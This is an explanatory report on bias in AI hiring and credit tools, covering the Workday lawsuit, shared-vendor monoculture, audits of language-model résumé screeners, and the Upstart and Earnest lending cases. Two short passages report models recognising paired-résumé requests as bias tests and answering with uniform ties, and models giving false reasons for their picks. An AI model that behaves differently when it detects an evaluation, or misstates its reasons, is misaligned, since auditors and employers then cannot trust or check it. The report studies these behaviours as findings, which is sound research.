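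Workday also warned that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in that period. Sellers (2026), in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, repeats the figure to show the scale of the case. The figure is a poor measure of how many people the AI affected, because it includes rejections by employers that never turned on the AI features.

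In March 2026 Lin held that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination law. Two federal appeals courts had held the opposite (HR Dive, 2026). In July Lin refused to let Workday appeal the point immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

A June ruling allowed claims under California law to proceed because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from its headquarters there. According to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, Judge Lin also kept a disability claim. The plaintiff, a cancer survivor with asthma, alleges that the tools can treat medical leave and similar patterns as proxies for illness. Insurance Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) lists employment gaps as another alleged proxy. Lin dismissed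 a claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not asked permission to add it.

In May, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler ruled that Workday need not give the plaintiffs its bias-testing data, because its lawyers selected the data and used the results to give legal advice (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*). Workday says publicly that it tests its products rigorously to confirm that they do not harm protected groups, but the plaintiffs cannot check those tests. Beeler also found that Workday does not control its customers' applicant data, although some customers had told the plaintiffs to get the data from Workday.

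On 14 September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify the case as a class action, which can include people who never signed up. Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026), in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, reports their allegation that Workday trains its AI on information about employers' existing workforces. If so, the tools could have the same fault as the filters in the invented example. Workday disputes this. It told Fortune (2025) that its AI only compares the qualifications in an application with those the employer has asked for, and that nobody trained it to use or identify race, age or disability. However, Amazon's models penalised the word "women's" without needing to identify anyone's sex.

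### Workday's filings of November 2026

Workday responded on 10 November with two filings, which Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises. One opposes the proposed classes, which Workday says would take in millions of applicants. The other asks Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined. The plaintiffs challenge three features:

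- **Candidate Skills Match** extracts skills from the job posting and the application, and reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low".
- **Spotlight** measures how well an application matches a requisition, the employer's internal request to fill a job.
- **Fetch** looks through past applicants and suggests some of them to recruiters for open jobs.

Workday argues that these features are too different to judge together because two companies built them and trained them on different data. Spotlight and Fetch came from HiredScore, which Workday bought in 2024 and has called a "separate product", according to People Matters. Each customer also decides whether to turn a feature on and how to configure it, and the customer's recruiters and managers decide whom to reject. Workday also says there is no evidence that its AI scored the overwhelming majority of the 15,000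 people.

These are serious arguments against a single joint lawsuit, but the features may still do harm. A recruiter who reads from the top of a ranked list makes every decision personally, yet may never open an application marked "low".

Workday also compares 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature with nearly 500 that had not. The plaintiffs reported either rejection or silence from both groups. This weakens any argument that rejections alone show the AI was responsible, but it is poor evidence that the AI made no difference, because most applications fail anyway. In 2024 employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday and made more than 27 million offers, or about one for every 13 applications. A feature could considerably lower an older applicant's chances even if most of that person's applications would have ended in rejection or silence without it.

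The plaintiffs' bigger difficulty is that they have not measured the effect on older applicants. Workday says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the available data did not include it, and gave no opinion on causation.

No court has found that Workday's tools discriminate. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, reported on 25 November that the request to break up the collective was still pending, with a hearing set for 9 March 2027. That hearing will be about whether the applicants can sue together, so it will not settle whether the tools discriminate.

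### One vendor, many employers

An applicant whom one hiring manager misjudges can try another employer, but that helps less if the second employer uses the same filter. Suppose ten employers each reject 40% of applicants. If their decisions are independent, about one person in 10,000 will be rejected by all ten. If they all use the same filter with the same criteria, 40% of applicants will be rejected by all ten.

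Researchers call this sharing *algorithmic monoculture*. One reason for it, according to *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023), is that few organisations can afford to build their own systems. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) recounts the case of Kyle Behm, who was rejected by one firm after another. He eventually learned that they all used the same algorithm, which had apparently marked him down because of a mental health condition.

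Employers can reject the same people even if their models aren't identical. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) proposed that systems with shared components would tend to fail the same people, and several of the researchers later tested the idea on real applicants. For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), Bommasani, Bana and colleagues obtained records of about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers from pymetrics, a company that screens applicants with online games. For each job, pymetrics trained a model to tell at least 50 of the employer's current staff from random people in its database. The models learned from past hiring, but they used game results instead of résumés.

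Among people who applied for four positions, the models recommended rejecting 10% from all four. Among those who applied for ten, they recommended rejecting 4% from all ten. If the decisions had been independent, the average rejection rate of 41.8% would have produced about 3% and less than 0.02%. These comparisons are rough because some positions were harder to get than others, but Bommasani and colleagues used each position's actual rejection rate and still found more people rejected everywhere than chance would produce. Few applicants had been scored by exactly the same model at two employers, but pymetrics reused each person's game results for 330 days, so different models were often scoring the same performance.

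Some of those people may have been weak candidates whom any competent recruiter would have rejected. Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of applicants' ability, so they could not tell how many of the rejections were mistakes. For comparison, they used a paired-résumé audit of 108 large US companies, which tested how employers treated invented applicants who differed in cues such as race or sex. Total failures in the audit were about as common as chance would predict. However, its designers had made the résumés equally appealing, which removed the weak candidates who might otherwise have failed everywhere. The comparison may therefore exaggerate how much of the pattern comes from sharing a vendor.

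Applying more widely would have helped. When the researchers ran 939 applicants through 495 pymetrics models, every applicant was recommended by at least 52. In a more realistic simulation, where applicants didn't apply for every job, they needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if decisions were independent.

*Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) summarises earlier theoretical work which found that monoculture can make employers worse off while improving the average outcome for applicants. Applicants whom every model rejects don't share in that improvement.

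The pymetrics data also showed racial gaps in individual positions that were easy to miss in the totals. Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of White applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a difference too small to prompt scrutiny under the usual US guideline. When Bommasani and colleagues examined positions separately, 10.6% had a gap against Black applicants large enough to prompt scrutiny under that guideline, and those positions received about a quarter of Black applicants' applications. Pymetrics had tried to remove such gaps from each model. Official guidance for New York City's audit law appears to allow audits that pool a vendor's results, which could miss these gaps.

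## Language models as résumé screeners

A general language model, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can screen résumés without records of an employer's past hiring. Someone writes a prompt, a set of instructions in ordinary language that might tell the model to act as a hiring manager. Software adds the job details and the applicant's résumé, then uses the model's answer, such as "yes" or "72", to advance or reject the application. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) suspect that many smaller companies and government agencies use general models like this without adapting them to hiring, although business secrecy makes that hard to check.

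A language model that screens résumés learned from a vast amount of human writing, including the prejudices in it, without using managers' past decisions as labels. Its developer then trained it further to give acceptable answers, a stage called post-training. Employers control neither stage, but they choose the wording of the prompt and the kind of answer, which can be a yes or no, a score, a checklist of requirements or a ranking of several applicants.

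### How a paired-résumé audit works

A language model has no list of word weights that an auditor could read, so researchers usually test it with a paired-résumé audit. An audit of this kind, covering 108 large US companies, served as a comparison for pymetrics. The two applications in a pair are identical except for one cue, usually the name, so only the cue or chance can explain a difference in the decisions. Economists first used the method on human employers. In an experiment published in 2004, résumés with distinctively White names received 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names.

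*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) applied the method to fourteen models released between May 2023 and April 2026. The study used about 6,000 real US advertisements for entry-level jobs and invented four pairs of applicants for each, which made 24,024 complete pairs. Both applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. Each prompt gave the employer, job title, location and date, followed by one applicant's profile, and instructed the model to answer only "yes" or "no" on whether to offer a phone screen.

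Both applicants in most pairs received the same answer, so the gap comes from the pairs with different answers. With GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, only the White applicant got a yes in 953 of the 24,024 pairs, and only the Black applicant did in 443. The difference of 510 pairs is an advantage of 2.12 percentage points for White names. If names had no effect, the 1,396 pairs with different answers would have split about evenly, and a split this uneven is very unlikely to be due to chance.

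### The reversal after 2023

None of the thirteen later models significantly favoured White names.

| Result | Models, with the gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Favoured White names | GPT-3.5-turbo (2.12) |
| Favoured Black names | Llama-3.1-8B (3.01), GLM-5.1 (1.60), DeepSeek-V3.1 (1.04), Qwen3.5-397B (1.04), Claude Haiku 4.5 (0.70), Gemma-4-31B (0.67), GPT-4o-mini (0.61) |
| Favoured Black names, but not significantly after correction for testing fourteen models | Grok-4.1-fast (0.40), Gemini-2.5-flash (0.37) |
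| No significant gap | Claude 3 Haiku, Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-oss-120b, GPT-5.4-mini |

The largest gap, 3.01 percentage points, means about 30 more callbacks per 1,000 applicants with Black names than per 1,000 with White names. Gao and colleagues copied the design of an audit of 108 US companies, in which employers favoured White names by 1.6 points.

The results for sex were similar. Gao and colleagues tested thirteen of the models on 48,048 pairs each, and GPT-3.5-turbo was again the exception, favouring men by 1.92 points. Ten models favoured women. The largest gap was 5.80 points, for Claude 3 Haiku, and the smallest was 0.18 points, for Gemma-4-31B, which was not a significant difference after correction. Gemini-2.5-flash and GPT-5.4-mini showed no gap.

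Only one model in the audit dates from 2023, so the audit provides little evidence from before the reversal. *BiasLab* (2026) cites earlier research by Wilson and Caliskan in which models also favoured White-associated names, in 85% of cases, although that research tested models that rank résumés by their similarity to a job description. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' post-training first pushed models past neutrality and then back towards it. That would fit OpenAI's models, which went from favouring White names to favouring Black names to no gap, but the audit did not test the explanation. Factors other than release date also matter. Two Llama models released four months apart had gaps of 3.01 and 0.16 points, and the larger model had the smaller gap. An employer whose supplier swaps one model for another could therefore see a gap shrink, grow or change direction.

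### What the design of an audit can change

Earlier research on charitable aid found that models favoured minority applicants when rating applications one at a time, but penalised some of them when ranking applications side by side. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) checked whether this also happens in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The models rated applications from 1 to 5, gave yes-or-no decisions and ranked applicants in groups of four.

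Vohra and Ravikiran did not find the reversal between formats. None of their 36 planned comparisons between White applicants and other groups showed a significant difference after correction for the number of tests. In hiring, Black applicants' ratings were 0.047 points higher than White applicants', about half the gap in the charity research. The yes-or-no decisions differed by 0.2 percentage points, indistinguishable from zero.

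An applicant's position in the list mattered at least as much as any name. Applicants listed first gained 0.11 places in the ranking, nearly twice the largest demographic effect, although the estimates were too imprecise to establish that the position effect was larger. Other tests have found much stronger order effects, and in the opposite direction. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) had four models choose between a stronger and a weaker résumé. All four chose the stronger one more often when it came second. Two, Nemotron-3-Ultra and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, chose it less than half the time when it came first. An employer that compares applicants side by side would need to run each comparison in both orders.

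Models can also detect an audit. When Vohra and Ravikiran submitted four applications that were identical except for the names, the models ranked all four equal every time. They did the same when the applications differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the ties are weak evidence of fairness. When asked what such a request was for, the models described it as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. When the researchers varied the quality of the applications as well as the names, the ties disappeared and only 2% of answers mentioned such a test. A side-by-side audit with identical résumés may therefore reveal very little about how a model ranks real applicants, whose résumés differ.

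Careless sampling can also create a false effect in an audit. Vohra and Ravikiran noticed that the groups in one part of the test had different applications, which made rewording the instructions seem to shift the racial gap by 0.32 rating points. When the groups had the same applications, the shift was 0.01.

The amount of realistic detail in the prompt is another design choice. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025), interview rates differed between groups by up to 12% once the prompts included company names, descriptions of company culture and instructions such as accepting only the top 10% of candidates.

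These findings limit what the fourteen-model audit can establish, but they don't overturn it. Gao and colleagues had each model judge one applicant at a time, so list order could not matter and the model could not compare matching applications. Their results are good evidence that, with that prompt, one old model favoured White names and several later ones favoured Black names, but poor evidence about a particular employer's screener, which will have a different prompt and usually a full job description.

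The two studies also conflict less than their titles suggest. Vohra and Ravikiran averaged results over five recent models and used only twelve base résumés for hiring, while the largest racial gap in the other audit came from a small model released in 2024. For recent models, both studies point to small average effects of names on shortlisting. Neither rules out a larger effect in settings it did not test.

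### Pay, and cues other than names

A model that favours women in hiring may still suggest paying them less. Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, asked models three separate questions about the same résumés: how qualified the candidate was, whether to hire them and what to pay them. Across the models, women were 14% more likely to be hired than otherwise identical men, and in almost all the results the models rated women as more qualified. Yet all the models except GPT-4 and Gemini offered women less money. An audit of hiring decisions alone would have found bias against men and missed the bias against women in pay.

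Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, found a similar pay gap with a wider set of cues. They made twelve versions of each of 2,484 anonymised résumés, covering two sexes and six racial or ethnic groups. They kept work history, education and skills the same but changed the name, title, pronouns and some of the descriptive wording, so that a man might be a "technical lead" and a woman a "people manager".

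Five models estimated a salary for every version, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert with fairness training. In all ten combinations of model and role, the male versions received higher average estimates, by 0.98% to 2.82%, or $756 to $2,715 a year. Differences between racial groups varied much more from model to model.

To find out which cues caused the gap, Keita and colleagues tested four of the models on 300 of the résumés, swapping the names and wording separately. The wording written for men raised the salary estimate in all eight combinations of model and role, while a man's name, title and pronouns raised it significantly in only four. Much of the apparent effect of sex therefore came from how the résumés described the candidates. Some of that wording could be relevant to pay, since a "business leader" may sound more senior. But research on real reference letters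 has found that they describe women in warmer terms and men in more assertive ones, so a model that rewards assertive wording can disadvantage women even after their names are removed.

Both pay studies used mostly older models, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, so they cannot establish whether the newest ones still have the gap.

There is less evidence on other protected characteristics. Keita and colleagues cite earlier research in which adding disability-related awards to an otherwise identical résumé lowered GPT-4's ranking of it. Roy and colleagues compared Indian surnames associated with disadvantaged castes and tribes with other Indian surnames and found no overall effect on scores, though individual scores could differ sharply. With two qualifications removed from an IT résumé, GPT-OSS-120B scored it 55 under the name Pooja Nadar and 78 under Pooja Duraisamy, although both names had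 scored 85 on the full version. Other pairs differed in the opposite direction.

### Prompts meant to reduce bias

The easiest remedy is to tell the model to be fair, but this doesn't work reliably. Gerszberg and colleagues tried adding an instruction to uphold the company's values of diversity, equity and inclusion, and also tried asking the model for its reasons. Neither consistently reduced the differences between the sexes, and asking for reasons made the models 15% to 40% less likely to hire candidates overall.

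Keita and colleagues prompted models to act as a senior expert with fairness training, but this did little better. They compared this role with another role in fifteen combinations of model and instruction. The expert role significantly narrowed the pay gap in seven and widened it in two. When the models were told to consider the whole profile, as a real screener would, only GPT-3.5's gap changed significantly, by $321.

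Karvonen and Marks found that anti-bias instructions that worked in a simple test stopped working once they added realistic company details. Keita and colleagues note that the resulting gaps favoured Black and female applicants. Karvonen and Marks had more success altering the model's internal activity related to race and sex, but an employer that only sends text to a commercial model cannot do that.

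Removing names is more reliable than asking a model to ignore them. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), a study of Japanese résumés, an automatic filter found every candidate's name. But a name filter would not remove the terms "people manager" and "technical lead".

### Choosing the better candidate

A screener that picked applicants at random would show no average gap in a paired-résumé audit, but it would be useless to employers. They also need *validity*, which here means that the screener responds to job qualifications and ignores irrelevant details.

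Real hiring records rarely identify the better applicant, so Castleman and colleagues built pairs of résumés in which the better applicant was clear. They collected 186 job descriptions and had language models write a résumé that met each job's requirements. They made the second résumé in each pair by removing one to three required qualifications or adding one to three preferred ones. The model under test could choose either résumé or decline to choose. These are the shares of correct choices for four of the nine models on the résumés written by Claude, which were slightly harder than Gemini's.

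| Model | One qualification apart | Two apart | Three apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87% | 97% | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 83% | 93% | 98% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50% | 74% | 86% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44% | 66% | 76% |

Most models' mistakes were refusals to choose, which do less harm if a person then looks at both résumés. But Llama 3.1 8B picked the weaker candidate in 65% of its mistakes. On real résumés from an online forum, average accuracy was 9 percentage points lower. Newer and larger models generally did better, so models released since then may do better still.

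The researchers also tested pairs of equally qualified candidates, where the correct response was to decline to choose. For software engineering jobs, Gemini 2.5 Pro declined 99% of the time and Llama 3.1 8B only 18%. Some models gave false reasons for their choices, such as better formatting when the formatting was much the same. When Castleman and colleagues forced a choice, the models selected White men least often, which supports the reversal that Gao and colleagues found. The differences between demographic groups were negligible for GPT-5 but not for Claude Sonnet 4, even though it was the most accurate model at identifying the better-qualified candidate.

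Validity also depends on whether the model is asked for a score or a yes-or-no answer. When Roy and colleagues removed three required qualifications from a software engineer's résumé, MiniMax-M3's average score for it fell from 72.0 to 59.5, but the same model shortlisted both versions every time when asked for a yes or no. A yes-or-no audit of names could therefore miss a name that lowers someone's score without changing the answer. Scores are more sensitive but harder to interpret. The cut-off score that best matched a model's own yes-or-no decisions ranged from 53 to 73 across models, so an employer that changes models cannot safely keep its old cut-off.

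A checklist does not ensure that a model notices missing requirements. When Roy and colleagues asked models to check each qualification separately, the models detected between 26% (MiniMax-M3) and 87% (DeepSeek-V4-Pro) of missing requirements.

The wording and layout of a résumé can also change a model's choice between candidates, even when the evidence of ability stays the same. In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (Chen and Xiao, 2026), such changes reversed 29.6% of choices by Llama-3.1-8B and 41.4% by Mistral-7B, both small models. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) reports that models also favour text that resembles their own output. An applicant could therefore gain an advantage by writing a résumé with the same model that the employer uses to screen it.

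All of these tests assess candidates only by their résumés, so they cannot establish that the people a model selects will do the job well or that the advertised requirements were necessary.

### People who decide with a recommendation in view

Employers often respond to concerns about bias by promising that a person makes the final decision. Human review helps only if reviewers notice the model's bad recommendations and reject them.

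In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues tested this with 528 people in the United States, who completed 1,526 usable hiring scenarios for 16 occupations. In each scenario, participants had four minutes to choose three of five male candidates. Two White candidates and two from one other racial group were equally qualified, and the fifth was clearly unsuitable. The researchers simulated the AI's recommendations to control how biased the recommendations were.

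Without recommendations, participants chose White and non-White candidates at similar rates. For high-status jobs, they chose more White than non-White candidates 49% of the time. That rose to 90% when the AI recommended only White candidates and fell to 9% when it recommended only non-White candidates. Participants also adopted milder bias, favouring White candidates 75% of the time when the AI favoured them about 74% of the time.

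Distrusting the AI reduced its influence but did not eliminate it. When the AI recommended only non-White candidates for high-status jobs, even participants who rated its advice as poor became about 45 percentage points less likely to favour White candidates. Taking a test of unconscious racial associations beforehand seemed to shift choices away from stereotypes by about 13%, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

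The experiment probably made it unusually easy to follow the AI. The four main candidates were equally good, so participants lost nothing by using the recommendation to break a tie, and the AI never recommended the unsuitable candidate. The results therefore don't show that people would choose a clearly worse candidate because a model recommended them. But many applicants for a real job are close in quality, and bias in those cases still determines who gets an interview.

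In an experiment for the European Commission, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI. The participants followed the advice in 55% of cases and were as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as a fair one. According to the EU Policy Lab (2025), an AI designed to be fair reduced gender bias in the decisions but did not eliminate it.

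The most encouraging evidence comes from actual recruiters. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) analysed 58,765 jobs at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where a matching system suggests candidates and recruiters can also search a database of CVs. They divided the selection rate for women in the database by the rate for men, so 1 means equal rates. The ratio was 0.70 for the AI's top suggestions, 0.81 for recruiters who skipped the suggestions and searched for themselves, and 0.85 for those who looked at the suggestions first and then searched.

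Recruiters chose when to use the suggestions, so the difference between 0.81 and 0.85 may reflect the kinds of jobs involved. The matching system was also not a general language model, and Jobindex hid names and photos. Still, these recruiters clearly did more than approve the AI's list. They contacted about 23 people per job and could look well beyond it, whereas the participants in Wilson and colleagues' study had five candidates and four minutes.

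Human review is therefore a weak safeguard when the reviewer mainly approves a model's shortlist. It is more likely to work when reviewers have time, form a view before they learn the model's recommendation, and look at applicants the model ranked low. Even then, they could easily miss a small, consistent bias. GPT-3.5-turbo's preference for White names produced a net difference of one callback for about every 47 pairs, and a recruiter reading real applications never has a matching résumé with a different name to compare.

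## Credit approval and pricing

A lender can use the same predictions from a scoring tool to decide whether to lend to an applicant and how much interest to charge. A disadvantaged group may therefore get fewer loans, pay more for them, or both.

### From predicted risk to an interest rate

The online lending platform Upstart explained how its tool set rates when it applied to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, for a promise not to take action against it. According to Upstart (2020), one model predicted default and another predicted early repayment. The tool assessed each combination of loan amount and duration separately, then set the interest rate and the most the applicant could borrow. It used more than 800 variables, including education and employment history, and was trained on more than 9 million repayment events.

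Default risk raises the rate because the borrowers who repay have to cover the losses on those who don't. Suppose a lender makes one-year loans, needs a 5% return after losses, and recovers nothing from defaulters. If *p* is the chance of default, the interest rate *r* has to satisfy

(1 − *p*) × (1 + *r*) = 1.05

A 5% chance of default then leads to a rate of about 10.5%, a 10% chance to 16.7% and a 20% chance to 31.3%.

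Borrowers who repay early can need a higher interest rate to be profitable, because a lender pays to find and check them before it earns any interest. Suppose a lender spends $30 arranging a $1,000 loan to someone who is certain to repay. Over a full year it needs $80 in interest, $50 for its return and $30 for its costs, so it charges 8%. If the borrower will repay after six months, the lender needs $55 in interest, $25 for its return and the same $30 for its costs, so it charges an annual rate of 11%. A group that tends to repay early could therefore pay higher rates even if its members never default.

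The CFPB (2020) explained in its reply that Upstart's tool approves an applicant if the assigned rate falls within the limits of the lender's programme. No loan on the platform could have an annual percentage rate above 35.99%. In the one-year example, a ceiling of 36% would exclude everyone whose chance of default is above about 23%.

Each lender on the platform also sets its own eligibility rules, and the tool evaluates only the people who meet them. The CFPB's promise did not cover those rules, and a test of the model alone would leave out anyone they had excluded.

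### Why approvals and prices need separate tests

A hypothetical lender has 100 applicants from each of two groups. Its tool assigns each applicant a rate of either 15% or 30%, and the lender is choosing between two ceilings.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants assigned 15% | 80 | 50 |
| Applicants assigned 30% | 20 | 50 |
| Approved with a 36% ceiling | 100 | 100 |
| Average rate with a 36% ceiling | 18% | 22.5% |
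| Approved with a 25% ceiling | 80 | 50 |
| Average rate with a 25% ceiling | 15% | 15% |

An auditor would find no gap between groups by comparing only approvals under the higher rate ceiling, or only prices under the lower one. The predictions are the same in both cases, but the lower ceiling removes the people with the highest rates from the price data.

Upstart's application listed higher denial rates and higher prices for protected groups as separate risks. Protect Borrowers' *Independent Monitor Ends Oversight of Upstart Network Amid Impasse* (2024) reports that the firm's independent monitor later found disparities for Black applicants in approvals but not in pricing. A rate ceiling can produce this pattern, but other causes could too.

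A price test can also miss people if it uses only completed loans, because some applicants turn down expensive offers. Comparing the rates the lender offered avoids this problem.

### The Earnest settlement

The Massachusetts Attorney General's case against Earnest Operations, a company that makes and refinances private student loans, involved inputs, fixed rules and staff discretion. *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025) made the agreement public on 10 July 2025. The details come from the settlement document, the *Assurance of Discontinuance*. Earnest denied the allegations and denied breaking any law. It settled without admitting anything, so no court tested the claims.

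Earnest's process generally had three stages, which it called "prescreen decline", "quick decline" and "risk score". The first two included "knockout rules", which automatically rejected applicants who did not meet minimum requirements. The models produced a score that served as a recommendation on whether to approve the applicant and at what interest rate.

Earnest launched its refinancing product in 2015. The first model for it was a scorecard, in which people chose the variables and weights they thought would predict default. Until 13 September 2017, one variable was the cohort default rate, a US Department of Education figure for how often a college's former students default on their loans. Two applicants with the same income and credit record could therefore receive different scores because former students of their colleges had defaulted at different rates. The Attorney General alleged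 that this made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely than White applicants to be penalised in both approvals and loan terms.

Regulators had long worried that judging applicants by their college could discriminate against minority borrowers. Senator Warren's office noted in a review of lenders' use of educational data that the CFPB had studied private student lenders' use of cohort default rates in a 2012 report. The settlement document does not include approval rates or prices by group, so it is impossible to tell how large the effect at Earnest was.

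**Immigration status.** Until 30 June 2023, Earnest's knockout rule rejected every applicant who was neither a citizen nor a green card holder. The rule applied at the prescreen stage, before Earnest assessed whether the person could repay, so changing the scoring model could not have helped these applicants. The Attorney General alleged that the rule created a risk of disparate outcomes by national origin.

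**Staff overrides.** Earnest's written policy required a senior credit officer or a committee to approve any exception to the model's recommendation. In practice, according to the Attorney General, underwriters could override the model on both approvals and prices until 2018. They had a five-page list of factors to consider, but no policy on how to balance them and no practice of recording exceptions. For example, an underwriter could give a discount to someone with a job at a top law firm even if the model's score corresponded to a higher rate. Some applicants with similar finances got different outcomes, and underwriters discussed their own biases in internal messages.

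**Training on past decisions.** In 2019 Earnest launched loans for current students. The Attorney General alleged that it designed the model for these loans, at least in part, to replicate its refinancing decisions. If so, the training labels were the company's own past judgements, as in the postcode example, where a tool learned from biased loan officers. Training on past decisions can also undo a correction. Earnest removed the cohort default rate from its refinancing model in 2017, but a model trained on decisions made before then could learn to penalise anything that correlated with a high rate.

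**Inaccurate reasons.** US law requires lenders to give rejected applicants specific reasons. Earnest's staff chose the reasons from a drop-down menu, but some versions left out educational variables that the models used. When the real reason was missing, staff picked another. Earnest later used a model to generate the reasons, but it sometimes failed to produce one. An employee then had to work out why the scoring model had rejected the applicant, without knowing how it reached its decision. An applicant who lost points because of their college could therefore receive a letter giving a different reason, and would have no grounds to suspect discrimination.

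The Attorney General alleged that Earnest never tested its models for disparate impact or checked the effect of particular inputs. Company policy required the compliance officer to receive written certification that each new criterion complied with fair-lending rules, but the officer never received any.

Earnest agreed to pay the $2.5 million and to stop using the cohort default rate and school rankings. It also had to end the immigration rule, use interpretable models, and test its models and knockout rules every year. Other events may trigger an extra test, such as a model update, a new model, a credible complaint from an employee, or a change in regulatory guidance or industry practice. Earnest must keep records of its underwriting decisions for four years. It must also send the Attorney General an initial compliance report, followed by annual reports for three years.

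The allegation about the cohort default rate relied on federal lending law, and the 2026 change to federal rules would make a similar claim harder to bring. But the Attorney General also alleged that the failure to test was an unfair practice under Massachusetts consumer protection law.

### What a flexible model can infer

Earnest's first scorecard was simple enough for a person to notice the variable that caused the problem. Many newer models can fit curves and combinations of inputs that a scorecard cannot. *Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2022) compared traditional and machine-learning predictions of default on US mortgages and found that Black and Hispanic borrowers were disproportionately less likely to gain from the switch to machine learning.

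They describe two ways a more flexible model can have such an effect. One is *triangulation*, in which the model infers an excluded characteristic from permitted inputs. Suppose two equally large groups have the same average number of credit accounts and the same average length of credit history. In Group A, people with long histories have many accounts and people with short histories have few. In Group B the pattern is reversed. Group A's default rate is 6% and Group B's is 12%, because Group B's jobs are less secure, which none of the inputs record.

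A model that adds points for each input predicts a 9% default risk for everyone, because neither input is informative by itself. A model that can combine the inputs predicts 6% for Group A and 12% for Group B. If the cut-off is 10%, the first model approves everyone, while the second rejects all of Group B, including the 88% who would have repaid.

The other route is through fitting risk more accurately, without inferring anyone's group. Suppose default risk rises slowly with debt at first and then very steeply. A straight line will understate the risk for the most indebted people, and a model that fits the curve will correct this. If more of one group's members have very high debts, that group will lose from the correction, even though the model treats equally indebted people alike. Removing proxies would not prevent this, since debt is relevant to whether someone can repay.

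Blattner and Nelson (2021) provide some evidence on which route matters more. In *How Costly is Noise?*, they trained several models to predict default, using data on 364,979 mortgage applicants. Their machine-learning models were better than a simpler statistical model at predicting whether an applicant belonged to a minority, so they had some capacity for triangulation. But training a separate model for each group, which gives the software the group information outright, had almost no effect on the accuracy gap between groups. The separate models also relied on similar variables in similar ways. This suggests that, at least in these data, working out an applicant's group would do little to improve a model's accuracy.

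A flexible model can also help disadvantaged borrowers. *Credit Scores* (2024) found that a more accurate machine-learning score would rate low-income, young and minority consumers more favourably. Upstart reported that in 2019 its own model approved 44% more people than a traditional model and charged them 4.79 percentage points less. Upstart built both models, so its figures are weaker evidence than an outside test.

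These findings can all be true because they use different comparisons. Replacing a crude credit score may help one group but help another group more. A lender that reports only how many more minority applicants it now approves has not shown whether the gap between groups narrowed.

### Thin credit files

People who have had few loans have "thin" credit files, which contain less information about whether they will repay, and better software cannot make up for what is missing. Blattner and Nelson measured how much this matters using TransUnion credit records for 50 million anonymised US consumers, linked to data on property and demographics. They inferred minority status from names and addresses and defined low-income applicants as the bottom quarter by income.

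Nobody can observe whether a rejected applicant would have repaid the mortgage, so Blattner and Nelson checked whether applicants fell at least 90 days behind on other debts, such as credit cards and car loans, within two years. They tested how well VantageScore 3.0, a widely used credit score, had predicted this. The score did 7% worse for minority applicants than for others, and 9% worse for low-income applicants than for higher-income ones, on a standard measure of how well a score ranks defaulters below other people.

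The score was less accurate for people with few accounts. Among those with one or two, it ranked a random defaulter below a random non-defaulter 72% of the time, compared with 85% for people with 10 to 14. Minority applicants were about twice as likely as others to have only one or two accounts. Differences in the amount of credit history, past defaults and types of account explained 46% to 53% of the accuracy gaps. Most of the remaining gap was among people who had never defaulted, perhaps because less stable incomes make a first default harder to predict. Adding records of payday loans did not narrow the gap.

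An inaccurate score can hurt an applicant even if it is right on average. In Blattner and Nelson's model of a lender, the lender knows how noisy the score is and gives a noisier one less weight. With a credit score as the only information, the calculation is

estimate = *w* × score + (1 − *w*) × average

where *w* is closer to 1 the more precise the score is, and the average is for all applicants in the group. Suppose creditworthiness runs from 0 to 100, the average is 50, and the lender requires an estimate of at least 60. An applicant who scores 70 gets an estimate of 66 if *w* is 0.8, and a loan. With a thin file and a *w* of 0.4, the same score leads to an estimate of 58 and a rejection.

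Noise can also work in an applicant's favour. If the lender required an estimate of only 45, someone who scored 40 would fail with a precise score (an estimate of 42) but pass with a noisy one (46). In the mortgage data, however, lenders approved only about 35% of minority applicants and over 50% of others, so most minority applicants needed to be rated above average to be approved.

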